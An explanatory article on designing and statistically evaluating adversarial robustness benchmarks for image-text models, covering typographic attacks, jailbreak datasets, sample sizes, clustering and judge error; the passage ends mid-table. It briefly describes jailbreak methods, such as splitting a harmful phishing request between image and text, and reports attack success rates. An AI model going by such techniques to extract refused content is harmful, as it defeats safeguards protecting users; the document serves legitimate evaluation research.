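# Building adversarial robustness benchmarks for image-text models: dataset size, category diversity and synthetic data

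## The parts of a robustness benchmark for image-text models

A vision-language model processes images and text together, for example to match photographs to captions or answer questions about a picture. A robustness benchmark for such models is a fixed set of misleading, harmful or difficult test inputs, with a rule for counting how often a model fails on them. Each input, called an item, is usually one image with one piece of text. Researchers use the failure rate to compare models or to check whether a defence works. Its reliability depends on which items the set includes and how the rule counts failures.

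### Two kinds of model

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, the embeddings of an image and its own caption move closer together, and those of mismatched pairs move apart. Afterwards the model can score any caption against any image by their cosine similarity:

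cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u is the embedding of the image and v that of the caption. To classify a photograph, an evaluator writes one caption for each candidate label ("a photo of a clock", "a photo of a taxi") and takes the label with the highest score. A CLIP-type model, as the term is used from here on, is any model that works in this way; SigLIP is another. It writes no text and cannot give an answer outside the evaluator's list.

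Generative models, such as GPT-4o and the openly available LLaVA, answer in text. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which developers connect CLIP's image network to a language model (Vicuna, in LLaVA's case), which then works from both the encoded image and the user's question. Because the answer is free text, an evaluator has to either restrict it or interpret it. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) restricted it in *SCAM*, a dataset of photographs with misleading handwriting in them. They asked what the image depicts, offered two options such as (a) clock and (b) taxi, and told the model to reply with the letter only. They randomized which letter stood for the object so that a habit of picking the first option would not distort the result. Fewer than 1% of the answers were in another form.

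Many generative models contain a CLIP-type image network, but there is only weak evidence that testing this network alone shows how robust the whole model is. Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the image network in a LLaVA model with one that had done better in their own test. They saw no clear gain in robustness, and overall performance fell. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it is reason enough to test both CLIP-type and generative models directly.

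### Four kinds of test input

A typographic attack places misleading readable text in an image so that the model reports the text instead of the object. Azuma and Matsui built RTA-100, a dataset of photographs of these attacks. In one example from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), they wrote "pen" on a tag, put the tag on a frisbee and photographed it.

Small optimised pixel changes are too slight for a person to notice. An algorithm searches for changes that push the model towards a wrong answer. According to *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, changing colour values by at most 1/255 is enough to make CLIP's predictions collapse. This is a single step on the scale of 0 to 255 that digital images usually use for each colour value.

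Jailbreak items are meant to make a model produce content it should refuse. For example, if a model declines a plain request for help with a phishing website, a jailbreak item might put part of the same request in the image and the rest in the text. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) report in *PHANTOM*, a dataset of ready-made jailbreak items, that current models remain vulnerable, particularly when the harmful intent is split between image and text. Only generative models can fail this way, because a CLIP-type model produces no content.

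Corrupted or unusual natural images, such as a street scene in fog or a photograph with motion blur, involve no attacker. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) has 42 corruptions at three strengths and seven transformations that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs. It includes only images that ResNet-50 models, an older type of image classifier, got wrong with less than 15% confidence in the correct class. People recognise about 90% of them.

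Robustness to one of these kinds of input does not imply robustness to another. Jia and colleagues tested 22 models, including six "robust CLIP" versions that other researchers had trained further to withstand pixel changes. These six scored 31.6% on RTA-100 and 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP models on both. An average over all four kinds of input would hide a difference like that, so benchmark designers need to state which kind their benchmark covers.

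### From a population to a judge

A benchmark is a sample, and its users mostly care about the larger population of situations that its items represent. In *New Report* (February 2026), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed items in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar items. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because it has to allow for the choice of items, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that one model is "more robust" than another is nearly always about generalized accuracy.

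Benchmark items can also fall outside the population they are meant to represent. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful text prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. Some were ordinary questions, such as how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten prompts in the political category, they judged one a clear violation of the provider's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Answering harmless prompts raises a model's measured failure rate even though the model has done nothing unsafe.

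Designers divide the population into categories, and jailbreaks can be categorized in two separate ways. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a text-only benchmark from an industry consortium, distinguishes hazards from attacks. Hazards are types of harm, such as violent crime or privacy violation, and attacks are the mechanisms used to obtain the harmful answer. Any attack can be combined with any hazard, so a benchmark may cover hazards well and attacks poorly, or the reverse.

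Each category contains seed intents, the underlying harmful requests. An attack turns a seed intent into an item, and one seed intent may give rise to several. In a typographic benchmark the photographed object plays the part of the seed and the misleading word is the attack. SCAM and PHANTOM have the same parts, though they look very different:

| Part | SCAM | PHANTOM |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Scenes with a misleading handwritten word | Harmful requests to generative models |
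| Categories | 10 groups of attack words | 10 categories, 55 subcategories |
| Seeds | 660 objects | 7,826 seed intents |
| Attacks | 206 words | 5 attack methods |
| Items | 1,162 | 47,524 |
| Judge | Comparison with the correct label | A publicly available classifier |
| Score | Accuracy with and without the word | Attack success rate |

PHANTOM has about six items per seed intent. Those six are variations on one request, so they carry less information than six unrelated items would.

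The judge decides whether a response counts as a failure. In SCAM this is trivial, since the model chose either the object or the attack word. For free text the judge is a person or another model, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a single attempt per item:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true share of unsafe responses, TPR is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. In their example, two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. This happens if the judge flags 90% of the unsafe and 30% of the safe responses from the first system, but 76% and 16% from the second. An evaluator therefore needs the judge's TPR and FPR for each system, not just its overall accuracy.

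In the MLCommons benchmark, the automated judge passed 16.4% of the responses that humans labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they labelled safe. If these rates held for all responses, the formula would give a measured rate of at least 37.9%, even for a system that never produced anything unsafe. The benchmark's overall measured rate under attack was 18.65%, so the error rates cannot apply to its responses as a whole. One plausible reason is that the human-labelled responses were harder to judge than the rest, which may contain more plain refusals. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

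### Three ways to score

Most scores compare a model's performance with and without an attack. In a paired design, the evaluator tests each item under both conditions, so differences between easy and hard items cancel out. The accuracy drop is accuracy without the attack minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of attack items on which the model fails, under a stated scoring rule. The resilience gap is the safe-response rate without the attack minus the safe-response rate under attack.

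The same set of answers can produce different robustness figures, depending on the measure. In an invented example, a model names the object correctly in 190 of 200 photographs (95%). After someone adds a misleading word to each scene, it names 130 correctly (65%), so accuracy drops by 30 points. If the attack success rate counts every wrong answer after the attack, it is 70 out of 200, or 35%. This is five points higher than the accuracy drop because it includes the model's error rate without the attack. Another evaluator might count only the items that the model got right beforehand. If 62 of those 190 changed from right to wrong, and the model corrected two of its ten earlier errors, the attack success rate under this rule is 62 out of 190, or 32.6%.

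The resilience gap applies the first of these calculations to refusals. If a model responds safely to 180 of 200 harmful requests in plain form (90%) and to 150 of them under attack (75%), the gap is 15 points. The attack success rate is 25%, and subtracting the 10% of responses that were unsafe without any attack gives the same 15 points.

In the MLCommons results the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The individual hazards show why the gap and the attack success rate belong side by side:

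| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Under attack, the systems failed at almost the same rate on violent crimes and sexual content. The attacks accounted for nearly all of the failures on violent crimes, but on sexual content the systems failed slightly more often without an attack. Three of the eight systems had negative gaps overall, meaning they failed less often under attack. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell whether those systems recognised the attack, failed to understand the altered request, or gave responses that the judge misread. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of safety on its own. A model that answers every harmful request, with or without an attack, also has a gap of zero.

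### SCAM and its predecessors

SCAM is a convenient running example because its items are paired by design and include real-world and synthetic versions of the same scenes. It has 1,162 photographs, taken by nine people with different phones, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. Westerhoff and colleagues made two more versions of every photograph. For NoSCAM, they covered the writing with the colour of the note. For SynthSCAM, they digitally put the same word back in a standard computer font and the colour of the original ink.

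Comparing NoSCAM with SCAM isolates the effect of the word, since the object, lighting and camera stay the same and the note is still present in NoSCAM, but blank. On average, the 99 CLIP-type models in the study were about 26 points less accurate on SCAM than on NoSCAM. Comparing SCAM with SynthSCAM shows what changes when software writes the word instead of a person.

SCAM asks the model to choose between two labels, the correct one and the attack word, so random guessing would be right half the time. A user who asks an open question about a photograph does not offer the model a wrong answer to choose, so SCAM's failure rates may not match those in ordinary use.

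Three earlier datasets also consist of photographs with misleading words physically in the scene. Westerhoff and colleagues report the counts in the first three columns of figures, and the last two columns are ratios of those counts.

| Dataset | Images | Objects | Attack words | Images per object | Images per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Materzynska+ | 180 | 20 | 8 | 9.0 | 22.5 |
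| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Published image counts for Materzynska+ differ. *Dyslexify* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, also gives 180, but *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) gives 171, in 19 categories. The difference is too small to affect any comparison in the table.

SCAM is only 16% larger than RTA-100 but more varied, with more than six times as many objects and about twice as many words. PAINT repeats objects and words even less often than SCAM, but its 110 images are enough for only coarse conclusions. Materzynska+ has more images than PAINT but only eight attack words, so a model that happens to be insensitive to two or three of them would look considerably more robust than it is.

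Anyone who builds such a set has to decide how many items to include, how varied to make them, and whether to photograph them, collect existing ones or generate them with software. PHANTOM has about 40 times as many items as SCAM, all generated by software, but each SCAM item shows a word that a person wrote and put next to an object.

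## How many test items are needed

PAINT has 110 photographs, SCAM has 1,162, and each hazard in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark has 24 seed prompts. Whether these numbers are enough depends on what an evaluator wants to conclude. A few dozen items can show that a model fails often, but it can take thousands to show that one model fails slightly less often than another. The standard sample-size calculation assumes that items are independent random draws from the population. Items in real benchmarks rarely are, so benchmarks usually need more items than it gives.

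### The margin of error of a failure rate

Suppose an evaluator scores each item as 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not. If the model fails on a share p of the population, the score of a random item has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The measured failure rate is the average of n such scores. The variances of independent scores add up to np(1 − p), and dividing the total score by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error:

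SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of samples, the measured failure rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. That distance is the margin of error. Accuracy is 1 minus the failure rate, so it has the same margin.

Three of the CLIP-type models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested scored just under 75% on SCAM. At an accuracy of 74%, p is 0.26 and √(0.26 × 0.74) is 0.439, which gives these margins for the four photographed datasets:

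| Dataset | Images | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | 110 | 4.2 points | ±8.2 points |
| Materzynska+ | 180 | 3.3 points | ±6.4 points |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | ±2.7 points |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |

A model that scores 74% on PAINT could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 66% to 82%. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items. Solving for n gives the number of items for a chosen margin E:

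n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E²

At 74% accuracy, a margin of ±5 points requires about 300 items, ±2 points about 1,850 and ±1 point about 7,400. For a given number of items, the margin is widest at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. On SCAM, it would be ±2.9 points for a model at 50%, compared with ±1.0 for GPT-4o, which scored 96.8%. A designer who does not yet know how often models will fail can assume 50% to be cautious.

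### Small sets and zero failures

The ±1.96 rule relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when a set contains only a few failures. If a model fails on one of 24 items, the measured failure rate is 4.2% and the rule gives an interval from −3.8% to 12.2%. If it fails on none, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though 24 items cannot prove that the model never fails.

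Exact intervals avoid this by using the binomial distribution directly. The upper limit is the failure rate at which this many failures or fewer would occur in 2.5% of samples, and the lower limit is the rate at which this many or more would occur in 2.5%. For one failure in 24, the exact interval runs from 0.1% to 21.1%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over possible failure rates and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the updated distribution after k failures in n items is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). For one failure in 24, this is Beta(2, 24), whose central 95% runs from 1.0% to 20.4%. Exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are often wider than necessary. Bayesian intervals are usually a little narrower, but they depend on the choice of prior, which can matter a good deal with 24 items and hardly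 ever does with 1,162.

Zero failures have a simple rule of their own. The chance that a model with failure rate p passes all n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n test items, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). That limit is about 12% for 24 items, 1.1% for 264 and 0.26% for 1,162.

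By this rule, the MLCommons baseline test is too small to confirm its top grade. Maple and colleagues award that grade, "Excellent", to systems with an unsafe-response rate of at most 0.1%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent prompts with no failures, but the baseline test has 264. One unsafe response out of 264 is 0.38%, so a system can earn the grade on this test only if it gives no unsafe responses. A system with a true rate of 1%, ten times the threshold, would still have about a 7% chance of doing so.

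### What 24 prompts per hazard can show

The 264 MLCommons prompts come from a public set of about 12,000. Maple and colleagues ran those prompts on 12 systems and kept the ones that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems responded safely and took the top 75 for each hazard. Two reviewers then chose 24 from each group of 75, preferring short, direct prompts that would be easy to transform into attacks.

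This makes sense for measuring how much an attack weakens a system. A prompt that never draws an unsafe response may not be harmful, and one that most systems already answer leaves few refusals for an attack to break. However, the prompts are not a random sample of each hazard, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge, so the baseline rates do not estimate how often systems respond unsafely to, for example, violent-crime prompts in general.

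The rates are also based on small counts. Eight systems answering 24 prompts produce 192 baseline responses per hazard, so the 1.56% baseline rate for violent crimes corresponds to three unsafe responses. An exact interval for three out of 192 runs from 0.3% to 4.5%, and even that is probably too narrow because all eight systems received the same 24 prompts. A single system has only 24 baseline responses per hazard, so at a true unsafe rate of 10%, the margin of error would be roughly ±12 points.

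Maple and colleagues publish no margins of error. They explain that the judge's error rate is above their target and that it returns only a yes or no, so any margin they could calculate would reflect sampling variation but not the judge's uncertainty. They also cite the small number of seeds, which they transformed repeatedly. They accepted a member organisation's suggestion that results this sensitive should appear only with margins, so they withhold the results of individual systems on individual hazards. Withholding these results seems right, given how wide the margins would be.

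They describe the release as a design study, a first run that measures how much each part of the process contributes to the overall variation so that they can size the next run. They single out the 24-seed baseline as the smallest sample in the process and the easiest to enlarge. Estimating an unsafe rate of 10% with a margin of ±5 points would take about 140 independent seeds per hazard, or around 1,500 in all.

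### Comparing two models

A comparison takes more items than a single estimate because both results are uncertain. Its power is the chance that the test detects a difference that really exists. The usual targets are 80% power and a 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none. If two models answer separate sets of items, the number of items per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d²

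Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a three-point difference between accuracies of 72.5% and 75.5% takes 7.84 × (0.1994 + 0.1850)/0.0009, or about 3,350 items per model, which is nearly three times the size of SCAM.

In practice both models usually answer the same items, which makes the comparison paired. Items that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which model is better, so only the disagreements count. For each item, let D be 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the difference d. Its variance is q − d², where q is the share of items on which exactly one model is right. The required number becomes:

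n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²)/d²

If the models differ on 15% of items, this gives 7.84 × 0.1491/0.0009, or about 1,300. The saving depends heavily on q:

| Items on which exactly one model is right | Items needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 15% | 1,300 |
| 25% | 2,170 |
| 38.5% (errors unrelated) | 3,350 |

The last row matches the unpaired result because pairing gains nothing when two models' errors are unrelated. The 15% is an assumption, and designers should replace it with a figure from a pilot test. Westerhoff and colleagues provide a rough comparison from testing individual models on photographed attacks and synthetic versions of the same scenes. The outcome differed between the two versions in about 15% of scenes for the average CLIP-type model and 19% for the average generative model. Two different models could disagree more often.

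McNemar's test is the standard test for paired results of this kind. In an invented example with 1,300 items, the outcomes are:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 864 | 117 |
| A wrong | 78 | 241 |

Model A scores 75.5% and model B 72.5%. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 195 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The test compares the two counts, b = 117 and c = 78:

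χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 39²/195 = 7.8

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so this is a clear difference (p ≈ 0.005). It would not be significant in an unpaired test on the same two accuracies (p ≈ 0.08).

When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test uses the binomial distribution with a probability of one half. Five disagreements that all favour the same model give p = 0.06, and six give p = 0.03. On a hazard with 24 prompts, one model must therefore do better on at least six, a difference of 25 percentage points, before the result could be significant.

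Published rankings often order models whose accuracies are too close to rank reliably. For three models trained on the same data, ViT-H-14, ViT-L-14 and ViT-g-14, Westerhoff and colleagues report accuracies of 62.96%, 62.53% and 61.93% on SCAM. The first and last differ by about 12 photographs. McNemar's test would find this difference significant only if the two models disagreed on no more than 37 photographs, about 3% of the set, which is unlikely when each gets more than a third of the set wrong. To check this, readers need a published record of each model's answer to each item, because accuracies alone do not show how often two models disagree.

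Comparing many models also produces false positives. If 99 models were all equally robust, testing all 4,851 pairs at the 5% level would still produce about 240 "significant" differences. An evaluator can reduce this number by choosing a few comparisons in advance or applying a stricter threshold.

### Repeated words, photographers and seed intents

All of these formulas count items as if each brought new information. In SCAM, however, 206 attack words appear in 1,162 photographs. If a model is unusually sensitive to the word "taxi", it will tend to fail on every photograph that contains it. Items that share a word, a photographer or a seed intent form a cluster. The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of the average:

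design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n/design effect

Here m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the results of two items from the same cluster. The items can be treated as independent if ρ is 0, and each cluster counts as a single item if ρ is 1. The formula follows from the variance of the sum of a cluster's results. That sum has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance, so its variance is m[1 + (m − 1)ρ] times that of one item, instead of m times.

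The next table uses ρ = 0.1 for items that share an attack word. This value is an assumption, because no published figure is available here. Accuracy is again 74%.

| Dataset | Images per word | Effective sample size (assumed ρ = 0.1) | Margin if independent | Margin with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | 1.3 | 107 | ±8.2 points | ±8.3 points |
| Materzynska+ | 22.5 | 57 | ±6.4 points | ±11.4 points |
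| RTA-100 | 10.0 | 526 | ±2.7 points | ±3.8 points |
| SCAM | 5.6 | 794 | ±2.5 points | ±3.1 points |

Under this assumption, the 180 images of Materzynska+ are less informative than the 110 of PAINT because they contain only eight words. SCAM's effective size is about two thirds of its nominal size. It also avoids repeating object-word pairs and contains 1,147 different ones.

Clustering by photographer could reduce SCAM's precision more than clustering by word. Its nine photographers took about 129 photographs each on average, using their own phones and handwriting. Westerhoff and colleagues found that models do worse when the sticky note takes up more of the image, so a photographer who habitually stood closer would have produced harder items. With an assumed ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 7.4, the effective sample size is 157 and the margin is ±6.9 points. More photographs from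 the same people would hardly help, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, here 9/0.05 = 180. Recruiting ten more photographers would improve precision more than taking a thousand more photographs with the same nine.

Once results are in, an evaluator does not have to assume ρ. A cluster-robust standard error adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

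SE² = Σ (sum of deviations in the cluster)²/n²

When failures bunch together, the deviations in a cluster have the same sign and their sum is large. The evaluator can also resample whole clusters at random many times and measure how much the failure rate varies. Either method should work well with 206 words as clusters, but nine photographers are too few for a reliable estimate. The simple design effect uses the average m, so it is too small when clusters are unequal.

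The number of items needed depends on which clusters matter, as PHANTOM shows. Gallivanone and colleagues produced its 47,524 attacks from 7,826 seed intents. If all the attacks were independent, the margin at a 50% failure rate would be ±0.4 points. If we assume a ρ of 0.5 between attacks on the same intent, the effective sample size is about 13,400 and the margin is ±0.8 points. Even with a ρ of 1, the margin would be only ±1.1 points, so repeating intents is not a major problem for PHANTOM's overall failure rate.

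There are only five attack methods. With an assumed ρ of 0.05 between attacks made by the same method, the effective sample size is about 100 and the margin about ±10 points. This wider margin applies to estimates of how a model would perform against attack methods in general. The five methods don't need to be treated as a sample if the evaluation is only about them, because they are then the whole population. This is the same choice as between NIST's generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy, and evaluators should state which of the two their margin describes.

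In the MLCommons benchmark, each cluster consists of the prompts made from one seed. If all eleven attacks in the published analysis were applied to every seed, each system would be tested on 2,904 attack prompts. Assuming a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between prompts from the same seed, these would provide as much information as about 726 independent prompts, and the margin of error on an unsafe rate of 18.65% would double from ±1.4 to ±2.8 percentage points.

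### Duplicates

A duplicate item adds no new information but still counts towards n. The risk of duplicates is greatest when designers merge existing benchmarks, many of which contain items from the same earlier benchmarks. Gallivanone and colleagues merged the harmful requests of four benchmarks: 1,953 from JailBreakV-28K, 1,671 from MM-SafetyBench, 1,500 from OmniSafeBench and 2,192 from SafeBench. They added 747 new requests on child safety, written with the help of GPT-5.4.

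To find duplicates, they used a small language model to turn each request into an embedding and compared every pair by cosine similarity, the measure CLIP-type models use to match images and captions. They then cleaned the set so that no two requests had a similarity above 90%. The five figures add up to 8,063 and the final set has 7,826, which suggests that this step removed 237 requests, or about 3%. A threshold of 85% flagged 376 requests (4.7%), and one of 80% flagged 661 (8.2%). Gallivanone and colleagues decided against a stricter cut because at 80% the method often grouped requests with different meanings.

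Even if all 661 requests were true duplicates, removing them would widen the overall margin of error by only about 4%. Duplicates can still distort a score, because a request that appears in three of the merged benchmarks counts three times. A category made up largely of such requests may also have few distinct ones. A text similarity check can miss two requests for the same thing in different words, and it does not compare the finished images.

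MemeSafetyBench contains 50,430 items that pair real internet memes with written instructions. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, removed near-identical instructions with MinHash, a fast method for estimating how much two texts overlap. Their procedure also generated instructions for every task type in a meme's category, so several items can share one image. Items that share an image are not duplicates, but they form clusters that a check on the instructions alone would not reveal.

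Test results can also reveal redundant items. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of text-only benchmarks, counts two items as redundant if their text is very similar or if models tend to get either both right or both wrong. The second check can catch differently worded items that test the same weakness. However, it requires results from many models, and a future model might get one item right and the other wrong.

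### How few items preserve a ranking

Many users care more about which models are more robust than about exact failure rates, and ranking models can take far fewer items than measuring those rates. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results of more than 100 generative models on 18 public benchmarks of general abilities, such as reading charts or answering science questions. The researchers ranked the models on a random sample of a benchmark's items and correlated that ranking with the full benchmark's. They repeated this 100 times for each sample size and averaged the results.

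About half of the items were enough for a correlation of 0.95, the level at which Zhang and colleagues treat results as nearly identical. The share varied between benchmarks and was close to 80% for the 50 best models on RealWorldQA. The 50 strongest models on a benchmark required more items than the 50 weakest, probably because their abilities are less uniform. Predicting the models' actual scores well enough to explain at least 95% of their variation took over 90% of the items.

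These figures probably make small sets look better than they are. Each sample is part of the full benchmark, so a half-sample is partly correlated with itself, and the full ranking has sampling error too. Even with a correlation of 0.95 across 50 models, closely ranked models can swap places. Half of SCAM, 581 photographs, would probably preserve the broad order of models whose accuracies run from about 34% to over 90%, but its margin of error, ±3.6 points at 74% accuracy, would be too wide to separate models two points apart. None of the 18 benchmarks was designed to measure robustness to attacks, so the 50% figure may not apply to adversarial robustness benchmarks.

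Wang and colleagues used subsets of five text-only benchmarks to predict models' scores on the full versions, with a statistical model fitted to other models' results. Random subsets of 50 items gave typical errors of 2.6 to 3.7 points, and random subsets of 500 gave 0.8 to 1.2. In HellaSwag, one of the five, 500 items are only 5% of the total of about 10,000. This finding looks different from the previous one, but the two are compatible because they use different measures. An error of one point is small on a scale from 0 to 100, but it is a large part of the variation among models that are only a few points apart.

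Wang and colleagues also searched for the most informative subsets and reduced the error to between 0.4 and 0.6 points with 500 items. Careful selection can save a lot of computing time when the new models resemble the old ones. Assuming that they do is risky for robustness tests, since a new defence may change which items a model fails on. Selection can also be much less accurate than random choice. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, two other selection methods had errors of about 7 points with 500 items, compared with 1.2 for random choice.

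### Errors that more items do not reduce

A larger sample reduces only random error. If the method for choosing items or judging responses is biased, the result will settle on the wrong value as the sample grows.

Maple and colleagues describe such a case. To choose each attack's settings, they tried several on three models and kept those with the highest success rates. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, is also among the eight systems in the benchmark, and one attack used a version of the same model to write its prompts. The model's measured drop in safety may therefore be too large. They calculate that leaving out the affected attack could lower the model's unsafe rate R by at most (1 − R)/10, and say this would not change its grade. If R were 30%, the limit would be 7 percentage points. Using more seeds would not reduce this bias.

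Judge error works in the same way. With p for the true failure rate, sensitivity for the judge's TPR and specificity for the share of safe responses that it correctly passes (1 − FPR), the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues becomes:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If a model fails on 10% of items and the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, the expected observed failure rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, nearly twice the true rate. With 50 items, a typical confidence interval would be 7% to 29%, which includes the true rate. With 47,524 items, as many as PHANTOM has, the interval would be 17.7% to 18.3%, so the estimate would be precise but the interval would exclude the true rate.

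An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this gives (0.18 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 10%, the true rate. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from human-labelled responses. If the specificity of 90% came from 100 safe responses, its standard error would be 3 points. That alone would put a margin of about ±6.6 points on the corrected rate, however many items the benchmark had. With 1,000 labelled safe responses, this part of the margin would fall to ±2.1 points. Beyond a certain benchmark size, adding human labels therefore narrows the margin more than adding items does.

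The labelled responses also have to resemble those in the benchmark, and the published MLCommons error rates cannot hold for that benchmark's responses as a whole. Maple and colleagues measured the rates on 859 labelled responses from only 15 seed prompts, 10 attacks and 12 systems, which did not cover two attacks they added later. Nine people labelled an initial 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final judgment, and one person labelled the rest. The full set is also clustered, with about 57 responses per seed, so at an assumed ρ of 0.1 it would be equivalent to about 130 independent responses.

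Judges can differ a great deal on the same material. Lee and colleagues compared four models with a human annotator on 390 responses from MemeSafetyBench. The question was whether each response had completed the task in the instruction:

| Judge | Agreement with the human | Correlation with the human |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.85 | 0.69 |
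| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | 0.38 |

With 390 responses, the margin on each agreement figure is at most ±5 points, so sampling error does not explain the gap between the best and the worst judge. The benchmark uses GPT-4o mini to judge task completion, which cost much less than o4-mini. The comparison did not test WildGuard, the separate model that decides whether a response is harmful. The sample contained equal numbers of instructions from each task type, so agreement on the benchmark as a whole could be somewhat higher or lower. High agreement can also be uninformative. If 80% of responses did not complete the task, a judge that always answered "not completed" would agree with the human 80% of the time.

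A judge's errors can also favour one model over another. According to Lee and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini was the worst of the four judges mainly because it counted refusals as completed tasks. This error penalises the models that refuse most. With a meme in the input, Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused 79% of harmful requests and completed 18%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 10% and completed 46%. If, for illustration, a judge counted half of all refusals as completions, the measured completion rates would rise to about 58% for Qwen and 51% for LLaVA. Qwen would then look less safe than LLaVA despite refusing far more often, and even a test set of 50,000 items would not correct the error.

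## How the mix of categories changes the result

A bigger test set does not correct an unrepresentative mix of categories. If a model fails on 80% of the items in one category and 20% in another, its overall failure rate can fall anywhere between those figures, depending on the share of items from each. The mix can therefore determine which of two models looks more robust, even when every item is sound and the judge makes no mistakes.

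### Five kinds of diversity

A benchmark can be varied in one respect and narrow in another. SCAM, a typographic benchmark, has far more objects and attack words than RTA-100, but all its words are English. Typographic benchmarks can vary in their objects, scenes and attack words, while jailbreak benchmarks can vary in their harm categories and attack families, each containing the items from one attack method. Both types can also vary in language and culture.

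PHANTOM covers harms more broadly than attacks. Gallivanone and colleagues took most of PHANTOM's 10 harm categories and 55 subcategories from an earlier benchmark, OmniSafeBench, and added child safety. They compared 13 attack methods in a pilot with 50 samples against one model and kept five, mainly based on their success rates and how much compute they needed. These five probably represent effective attacks that need little compute better than they represent attacks in general.

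Language can matter as much as the type of harm. Gallivanone and colleagues also translated attacks and ran them on nine openly available models. DeepSeek-VL2 failed on 60.4% of the original attacks and 14.1% of the Turkish versions, while Qwen3-VL-30B failed on 53.5% of the originals and 69.1% of the Turkish versions. The researchers suggest that some models don't understand complicated requests after translation and give irrelevant answers, which the judge counts as safe. A low failure rate in a language may therefore reflect poor ability in that language. Translated requests also keep their original subject matter, so they add little cultural diversity.

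### A total is a weighted sum

Any total failure rate is a weighted sum of the category rates:

total = Σ W_h × p_h

Here p_h is the failure rate in category h and W_h is that category's weight, with all weights adding up to 1. If an evaluator divides all failures by all items, each category's weight is its share of the items. An evaluator can also give every category the same weight, whatever its size.

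Gallivanone and colleagues tested each model on 20 items per subcategory, or 1,100 per attack family. A category with eight subcategories therefore has twice the weight of one with four. The next table gives two models' failure rates in the FC ATTACK family. The averages weighted equally and by seed intents are calculated from the published rates.

| Category | Seed intents | Test items | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
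|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social risks | 988 | 80 | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Privacy and data | 504 | 100 | 57.0% | 85.0% |
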